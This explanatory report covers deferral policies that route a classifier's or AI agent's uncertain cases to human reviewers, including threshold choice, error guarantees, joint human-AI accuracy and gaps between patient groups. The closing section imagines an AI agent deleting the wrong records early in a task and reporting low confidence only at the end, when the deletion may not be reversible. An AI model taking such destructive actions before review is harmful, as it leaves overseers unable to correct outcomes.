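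Pearson tested this with synthetic fraud analysts on about 29,000 synthetic suspicious bank-account applications, of which 12% were fraudulent. Random noise altered 20% of the test cases. The table shows the weighted number of mistakes per 100 applications, with five analysts and 40% of applications deferred. A missed fraud counts as 1 and a false alarm as 0.056.

| Type of noise | Random deferral | Least familiar first | Trained deferral | Trained, with density adjustment | Switching |
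|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical features only | 5.25 | 5.36 | 5.07 | 4.93 | 5.06 |
| Categorical features only | 5.31 | 5.23 | 5.07 | 4.80 | 4.81 |
| All features, low | 5.70 | 5.39 | 5.55 | 5.17 | 5.18 |
| All features, medium | 6.04 | 5.71 | 5.84 | 5.41 | 5.25 |
| All features, high | 6.08 | 5.75 | 5.89 | 5.48 | 4.83 |

The density adjustment lowers the classifier's confidence on unfamiliar cases and moves each analyst's estimated accuracy towards that analyst's average. The adjustment performs as well as switching when the noise is mild. With high noise, switching has an 18% lower cost than ordinary trained deferral, probably because severely altered cases are easy to detect.

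Across 500 combinations of noise, staffing, deferral rate and available data, whether trained deferral beat deferring the least familiar cases depended on how much the data had changed. Trained deferral did better in about 94% of combinations with the three milder noise settings and a deferral rate of 40% or 50%. Deferring the least familiar cases did better in about 78% of combinations with medium or high noise.

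The "least familiar first" policy assigns its cases to analysts at random, while switching chooses analysts by their past accuracy. Part of switching's advantage may therefore come from choosing better analysts rather than combining two policies. Pearson didn't include a MaxProb threshold, so these results don't show whether switching beats the simplest policy. They also don't show how real analysts cope with applications unlike any they have seen, because the analysts' decisions come from a formula.

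### Choosing with the data at hand

A clinic without records of its doctors' decisions can't learn which cases they judge accurately, so it should begin with a threshold on the expected loss from keeping each of the classifier's labels. If it has true labels for past cases, it can check whether the classifier's confidence matches its accuracy within each predicted class, and adjust the confidence where it doesn't. In the river study, this correction gave most of the benefit of a more elaborate error model.

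The doctors' recorded decisions are useful when their advantage over the classifier varies in ways the classifier's confidence doesn't reflect, as with a specialist. A separate deferral model is then easier to maintain, because the clinic can refit it without touching the classifier and can usually change the deferral rate by moving a threshold. A "defer" class makes more sense if the clinic is training a classifier anyway, its costs are settled and its doctors have read the training photographs. Either kind of deferral model can be wrong, so *Learning to Defer with an Uncertain Rejector via Conformal Prediction* (2026) adds an uncertainty estimate to the deferral decision, which can show when the choice between model and person is unclear.

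A comparison of the deferral model with a threshold should use cases from a later period or a different site than the cases used to fit the model. A random split of old cases does not reveal the problem that affected the policies at the new river stations. If the deferral model beats the threshold only on the random split, the clinic should keep the threshold.

Where new equipment or patient groups are likely, either policy needs a separate check for unfamiliar inputs and a plan for the cases it flags. Doctors could read all of them if there are few. If the check flags more cases than they can read, as the gate did at all ten river stations, the clinic should stop using the classifier on the new source until it has labelled enough cases to measure the error rate on it.

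## Setting the threshold and testing the policy with reviewers

After choosing a score or a deferral model, a clinic must decide how many cases to send to its doctors. A badly placed threshold can leave the classifier too many cases that it gets wrong, or send the doctors more cases than they can read. The threshold also determines which cases the doctors see, so the clinic has to measure how well they do on those cases in particular.

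### Choosing a threshold on held-out cases

The clinic needs labelled photographs that nobody used to train the classifier or choose the score. Suppose it has 1,000 of them and the classifier gets 95 wrong.

| Deferral score | Photographs | Errors | Error rate in this band | Error rate if the clinic keeps this band and all lower ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.05 | 500 | 5 | 1% | 1.0% |
| 0.05–0.10 | 200 | 10 | 5% | 2.1% |
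| 0.10–0.20 | 100 | 15 | 15% | 3.8% |
| 0.20–0.35 | 100 | 25 | 25% | 6.1% |
| 0.35–0.50 | 100 | 40 | 40% | 9.5% |

If the doctor makes no mistakes and a review costs a fifth as much as an error, the clinic should defer every band with an error rate above 20%. That puts the threshold at 0.20 and sends 200 photographs to the doctor. If the clinic wants an error rate of at most 3% on the photographs it keeps, the threshold is 0.10 and the doctor reads 300. If the doctor only has time for 100, the threshold is 0.35 and the error rate on the rest is 6.1%. A clinic that wants the 3% limit but has time for only 100 readings needs a better classifier or more doctors.

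A policy can meet a risk limit on average even if the classifier is often wrong within one range of scores. With a limit of 6.5%, the clinic could keep the photographs scoring between 0.20 and 0.35, where the classifier is wrong a quarter of the time, because the 500 easiest photographs keep the average error rate low. The error rate just below the threshold is therefore worth checking as well as the average.

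Muric and Minton simulated a two-class policy that sends every case scoring between a lower and an upper cut-off to a reviewer. They used 10,000 cases, assumed that reviewers make no mistakes, and counted the positive cases that ended up with the right label. They report that this count depended mainly on the lower cut-off and less on the upper one. By their formula, the upper cut-off can't affect it at all, because every positive case above the lower cut-off gets the right label from either the model or a reviewer. Maximising the count under a review budget would push both cut-offs towards zero and label nearly every case positive. The simulation avoids this by never setting the upper cut-off below 0.5.

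### When the share of hard cases rises

Even with a fixed threshold, the number of reviews changes with the share of hard cases. Suppose a clinic receives 1,000 photographs a day, of which 10% are hard, and its threshold defers 80% of the hard ones and 5% of the easy ones. The doctors get 80 + 45 = 125 photographs a day, within their limit of 150. If the share of hard photographs rises to 30%, they get 240 + 35 = 275, which exceeds their limit, and the backlog grows by 125 a day.

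The clinic could raise the threshold so that only the 150 highest-scoring photographs go to the doctors. Even if all of those are hard, the classifier has to label another 150 hard photographs a day itself, instead of 60. If it gets 30% of them wrong, its errors on hard photographs rise from 18 to 45. So the clinic has to decide in advance whether a surge leads to delays, more errors or extra staff. It should also track the share of cases deferred each day, which needs no true labels and can give an early sign that the inputs have changed.

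In *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*, the policy sends an ultrasound image to a radiologist if five networks disagree too much, or if their average probability of cancer is neither low enough to advise against a biopsy nor high enough to recommend one. With the disagreement threshold set to let 80% of images through, the second condition raised the share radiologists had to read from 20% to 31%.

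The team then applied a stricter version, designed to let only 50% of images through without review, to 614 images from another collection without further changes. It sent 83.7% of them to radiologists, compared with about half expected on familiar data. The increase was partly justified, because the networks separated benign from malignant nodules much less well on the new images (AUROC 0.79, down from 0.94).

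### Turning a measured error rate into a guarantee

A threshold that just meets a limit on held-out data can easily miss it on new cases. In the thyroid study, the team chose the cut-off for advising against a biopsy so that at least 98% of the images given that advice were benign. Across five splits of the data, the cut-off ranged from 0.010 to 0.378. On new images from the same collection, the benign share averaged 97.8%, slightly below the target.

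It is safer to calculate how high the true error rate could plausibly be. If the classifier makes k errors on m kept cases, the upper bound b is the error rate at which k or fewer errors would occur with a small probability δ. With no errors in 100 cases and δ = 0.05, (1 − b)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so b is about 3%. With 9 errors in 300 cases, the measured rate is 3% but the bound is about 5.2%.

This bound is valid for a single threshold chosen in advance. Geifman and El-Yaniv extended it to a binary search over thresholds. Their algorithm sorts the calibration cases by score and computes the bound at a middle threshold. It tries a looser threshold if the bound is below the target and a stricter one if not, halving the range each time. With 5,000 cases this takes 13 steps, and dividing δ by 13 makes all 13 bounds hold simultaneously with the required confidence.

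They tested the algorithm on CIFAR-10 at 99.9% confidence. For a target error rate of 2%, it kept 84.7% of the test images with an error rate of 1.5%, and the test error was below the reported bound for all six targets. However, the reported bounds look too low for that confidence. For the 1% target, the network made about 31 errors on about 3,900 kept calibration images, which gives a bound of about 1.5% under the paper's formula, not the reported 0.99%. This doesn't affect the theorem, but the experiment doesn't establish a 1% error rate at 99.9% confidence.

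*ShiftGuard* is a current version of the method with a fixed list of thresholds in place of the search. The procedure has four steps:

1. Fix 21 candidate thresholds per score, using data separate from the calibration set.
2. Compute the upper bound on the error rate at each threshold.
3. Divide δ by the number of rules under test, which was 315 for five scores, 21 thresholds and three calibration sizes.
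4. Choose the threshold that keeps the most cases among those with a bound below the target. If there is none, keep nothing.

Dividing δ by 315 increases the number of cases needed for certification. With δ = 0.05, a clinic can certify a 5% error rate from 59 kept cases without an error if it tests a single rule, but it needs 171 if it tests 315. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, a 5% error rate couldn't be certified for two of the five scores with 250 calibration images. With 1,000 images, predictive entropy kept 84.8% of the test images with an error rate of 2.05%, so the policy deferred more images than the 5% target required. A clinic loses less coverage to this correction if it settles on one score and a few thresholds beforehand.

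Without the bound, the loosest threshold that meets the limit on the calibration data can exceed it on new cases. Suppose the limit is 5%, but the score is useless and the classifier is wrong on 6% of cases at every threshold. If the most confident calibration case happens to be correct, as it is 94% of the time, at least one threshold appears to meet the limit, but the true error rate is 6% whichever threshold the clinic picks. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact counterexample to a published rule of this kind that already includes a small safety buffer. The paper's own method first certifies a cautious threshold on separate data, then loosens it by a limited number of cases.

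The simple rule works better when the score ranks errors well. Angelopoulos (2026) proves in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* that how much the rule's error rate can exceed the limit α depends on how far the threshold moves when one calibration case is removed. If the largest such move averages K places in the ranking, the excess is at most 2 × max(α, 1 − α) × K/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration cases. With α = 0.1, n = 1,000 and K = 3, this bound is about half a percentage point.

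Angelopoulos estimated the excess at 0.6 points on ImageNet, using MaxProb, 1,000 calibration images and a target accuracy of 90%. Correcting the rule raised accuracy from just under 90% to just over. The estimate came from resampling the calibration data, and there is no general proof yet that this method is reliable.

Angelopoulos' guarantee is also weaker than the one in *ShiftGuard*, because it holds on average over possible calibration sets. Some clinics could exceed the limit as long as others stay far enough below it. *ShiftGuard* guarantees that at least 95% of calibration sets lead to a threshold that meets the limit, so a hospital that will calibrate only once has good reason to prefer it.

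Both kinds of guarantee require the calibration cases to represent future ones. A new camera breaks this assumption, and photographs of both eyes of one patient provide less information than two independent cases. Neither guarantee covers a particular patient, a subgroup or the cases sent to the doctor.

The clinic also needs a plan for when the calibration data don't support the target. *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (2026) describes one in which the clinic uses 120 to 300 local cases and sets the threshold to accept half of them automatically. The clinic then checks whether a lower confidence bound on the success rate of the accepted cases meets the clinical target. If it doesn't, the clinic tries a score based on five runs, which takes more compute. If that fails too, clinicians review every case while the team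 investigates. Such small samples support only modest targets. Even if all 60 cases accepted from a sample of 120 are correct, the lower bound is only 95.7%.

### The accuracy of the whole system

Selective risk covers only the cases the classifier keeps. If a clinic keeps 80% of cases with an error rate of 5%, and its doctors are wrong on 25% of the deferred ones, the overall error rate is:

0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 25% = 9%

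Doctors who are wrong on 10% of all cases may well be wrong on 25% of the deferred ones, because these are harder. At that rate, the doctors make more than half of all errors, although they read only a fifth of the cases. Using their average of 10% instead would give an overall error rate of 6%, which is too low.

Whether deferral helps depends on how often the classifier would have been wrong on the deferred cases. If it would have been wrong on 30% of them, deferral lowers the overall error rate from 10% to 9%. If it would have been wrong on only 20%, deferral raises the overall error rate from 8% to 9%, even though selective risk is the same in both situations.

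Konuk, Welch and colleagues (2024), in *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation*, measured the combined error of a classifier and real doctors on ultrasound images of ovarian tumours from 3,652 patients. The diagnoses came from tissue samples, and about 14 doctors had assessed each examination. For every coverage level, the team added the classifier's errors on the cases it kept to the doctors' errors on the rest, which gives a joint risk-coverage curve.

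The doctors made more errors on the cases where the classifier was uncertain, but still fewer than the classifier did, so combining the two worked better than using either alone. Deferring beyond a certain point made the results worse, because the doctors then received cases that the classifier handled better. An ordinary risk-coverage curve can't show this turning point. On images from unfamiliar ultrasound devices, the combined system had an F1 score about 4% higher than either alone and needed 75% less of the doctors' time.

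On familiar data, the best share of cases to defer was 40% for one type of network and 5% for another, and it was higher for new hospitals. Konuk and colleagues warn that a threshold chosen on the original data may not suit a new site. They also report that temperature scaling did best in combination with doctors, although it looked unremarkable on the usual measures. The evidence for that ranking is weak because the familiar test set had only 278 patients and the team used the test results to pick the best uncertainty measure for each network. The methods barely differed when averaged over coverage levels from 50% to 100%, and the ordinary network did as well as any.

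Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, applied the same calculation to AI agents, language models that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks. Sixteen agents audited 750 patient records, for example to determine whether a patient developed a kidney injury after a scan. The team used half of the cases to choose a threshold on each agent's stated confidence, then tested it unchanged on the other half. A policy passed only if the lower confidence bound on overall accuracy met the target. Across a range of targets, 46% of policies passed when the team aimed exactly at the target on the first half, and 95% when they aimed five points above it.

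Two agents with almost the same accuracy needed different amounts of review. To pass at a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 (72.8% accurate alone) had to send 39.2% of cases to a person, and Claude Sonnet 5 (72.5%) had to send 29.6%. Sonnet 5's stated confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones better than GPT-5.4's did.

No one reviewed the deferred audits, though. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would be right on 90% of them, however many cases the policy deferred, which is hard to reconcile with the ovarian tumour results. Their break-even figures are more informative. Sonnet 5's policy would still pass if reviewers were right on 68% of deferred cases, while GPT-5.6-Luna's would need them to be right on 89%.

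The choice of test cases can also make the combined result look too good. *ConfTriage* (2026) gives an upper bound on the joint error of kept and deferred cases for lung nodules on CT scans. But its dataset leaves out nodules that radiologists gave a middle rating for malignancy, on the grounds that they are too ambiguous. A deferral policy would be most likely to send those nodules to a doctor, and doctors would be most likely to disagree about them.

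### How people treat a deferred case

Recorded readings show how doctors judge a case on its own, but doctors may judge it differently when they know that a model has deferred it. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* cites an experiment by Elizabeth Bondi and colleagues (2022) in which people looked for animals in photographs from wildlife cameras. People were more accurate when the system told them that it had deferred the photograph but didn't show them the model's prediction.

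Showing reviewers the model's prediction could do harm because the model is often wrong on deferred cases, and reviewers who rely on its answer will repeat some of its errors. If a doctor would be right on 75% of deferred cases and the model on 60%, adopting the model's label on a random half of them would lower the doctor's accuracy to 67.5%. A doctor who could tell when the model was right would gain from seeing its answer, so a clinic should test both formats, with and without the prediction, on its own staff.

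Deferral also changes the mix of cases that reviewers see. In *Does Image Disagreement Help Decide Which Breast Ultrasound Predictions to Defer?* (2026), a fixed cut-off deferred a larger share of malignant cases than of benign ones, so malignant cases were over-represented in the review queue. This could make each review more productive, but it also makes delays more dangerous. Results after review would also depend on who reads the cases, what extra imaging they can order and how they settle disagreements, none of which a replay of old data can measure.

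### Estimating the effect in practice

After running a system for some months, a clinic may want to know what deferral has changed. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* treats this as a causal question and distinguishes two situations.

If the clinic has logged the model's predictions for deferred cases, which takes little effort, it can compare them directly with the reviewers' answers. Suppose it deferred 200 of 1,000 cases, and the reviewers were right on 150 of them, while the model would have been right on 140. Deferral raised accuracy by 5 percentage points on the deferred cases and by 1 point overall.

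Without those predictions, the clinic can compare cases just below and just above the threshold. This is a regression discontinuity design, a standard method in economics. Suppose the model is right on 82% of cases just below the threshold, and reviewers are right on 88% of those just above it. If the two groups are otherwise alike, deferral raises accuracy at the threshold by 6 percentage points, and the clinic would make fewer errors by deferring slightly more cases. The estimate applies only near the threshold, and it requires true labels for cases on both sides.

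Both methods assume that deferring one case doesn't affect the outcome of another. This assumption fails when the review queue is overloaded, because each additional case delays the others or leaves reviewers less time for them. Comparing cases within the system would not show this harm, but comparing whole clinics or time periods could.

A randomised trial can measure the effect of a whole workflow. The MASAI trial in Sweden assigned more than 100,000 women either to standard breast screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening in which an AI risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The AI group needed about 44% fewer readings, and the radiologists found more cancers. According to results published in January 2026, 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women were diagnosed between screening rounds in the AI group, compared with 1.76 under standard screening.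 This result met the trial's criterion for being no worse than standard screening.

The trial is good evidence that the programme can safely use a score to allocate radiologists' reading time. It is weaker evidence for full automation, since at least one radiologist still read every mammogram. The radiologists also saw the AI's marks on suspicious areas, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from routing and how much came from the marks.

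### Gaps between groups of patients

A deferral policy can lower the average error rate and still leave one group worse off. In this example, a clinic has 1,000 photographs from each of two groups and defers 200 from each.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors without deferral | 100 | 150 |
| Error rate without deferral | 10% | 15% |
| Errors among the 200 deferred | 80 | 15 |
| Error rate on kept photographs | 2.5% | 16.9% |

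The overall error rate on kept photographs falls from 12.5% to 9.7%, but the gap between the groups grows from 5 points to more than 14. Group B's error rate rises because the classifier is more confident in its wrong predictions for that group than in its correct ones. This can happen when the classifier relies on a cue that is misleading for one group. In 2021, Erik Jones, Shiori Sagawa and colleagues reported for both images and text that abstaining on uncertain cases raised average accuracy but could widen the gaps between groups, and sometimes lowered accuracy for the group that already had the lowest accuracy.

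A separate risk-coverage curve for each group reveals the problem. If a group's error rate on kept cases stays flat or rises as the clinic defers more cases, the score isn't ranking that group's errors as more uncertain than its correct predictions, and a stricter threshold won't help. A guarantee on the overall error rate doesn't rule this out. If a group makes up 10% of the kept cases, the classifier could be wrong on half of that group's cases while the overall error rate is only 5%. Certifying each group separately requires enough labelled cases from each, and these are hardest to get for small groups.

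The clinic should also compare how often it defers cases from each group and how accurate the reviewers are on those cases. Accurate reviewers can close a gap, although a group with many deferrals may wait longer for results. Among the cases kept, the number of missed cancers matters more than the shares of malignant and benign cases. Equal shares wouldn't be a sensible aim, and nobody knows the diagnosis when the policy is applied. In the breast ultrasound study, the shares differed, and one model missed 46 cancers among the kept cases.

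### Deferral that comes too late

A classifier makes one prediction, so the policy can check it before anyone acts. An AI agent may take dozens of steps, and an early mistake can affect all the later ones. Suppose an agent deletes the wrong records at step 3 and reports low confidence at step 20. A reviewer can reject the final report but may not be able to restore the records. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that confidence at the last step comes too late. A useful policy needs an estimate during the task, and it must account for whether stepping in at that point would change the outcome.

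Accurate confidence at each step doesn't guarantee accurate confidence in the whole task. Suppose a task has two steps, and the agent is 90% confident and right 90% of the time on each. It completes 90% of tasks correctly if the errors always occur together, 81% if they are independent, and 80% if they never occur together. Lin and colleagues prove the general point with a counterexample and show that errors in real agent runs are linked from step to step.

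In tests of four models on tasks of up to 50 steps, the agents' stated confidence didn't consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over all steps also hid overconfidence late in the tasks. For example, if an agent always reports 70% confidence but is right 80% of the time in the first half of the steps and 60% in the second half, its confidence matches its overall accuracy. Checking calibration separately for early, middle and late steps reveals the late overconfidence.

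Policies that bring in a person during a task are also harder to test. Chatrath and colleagues could try many thresholds on the same saved audits because a person would step in only after the agent had finished. If a person corrects step 5, the later steps change, so the saved run no longer shows what would have happened. The team would have to run or simulate the task again under each policy. A final check is enough when the agent only writes a report that someone can discard, but if the agent can send a payment or change a patient's record, a person has to review that action before the agent takes it.
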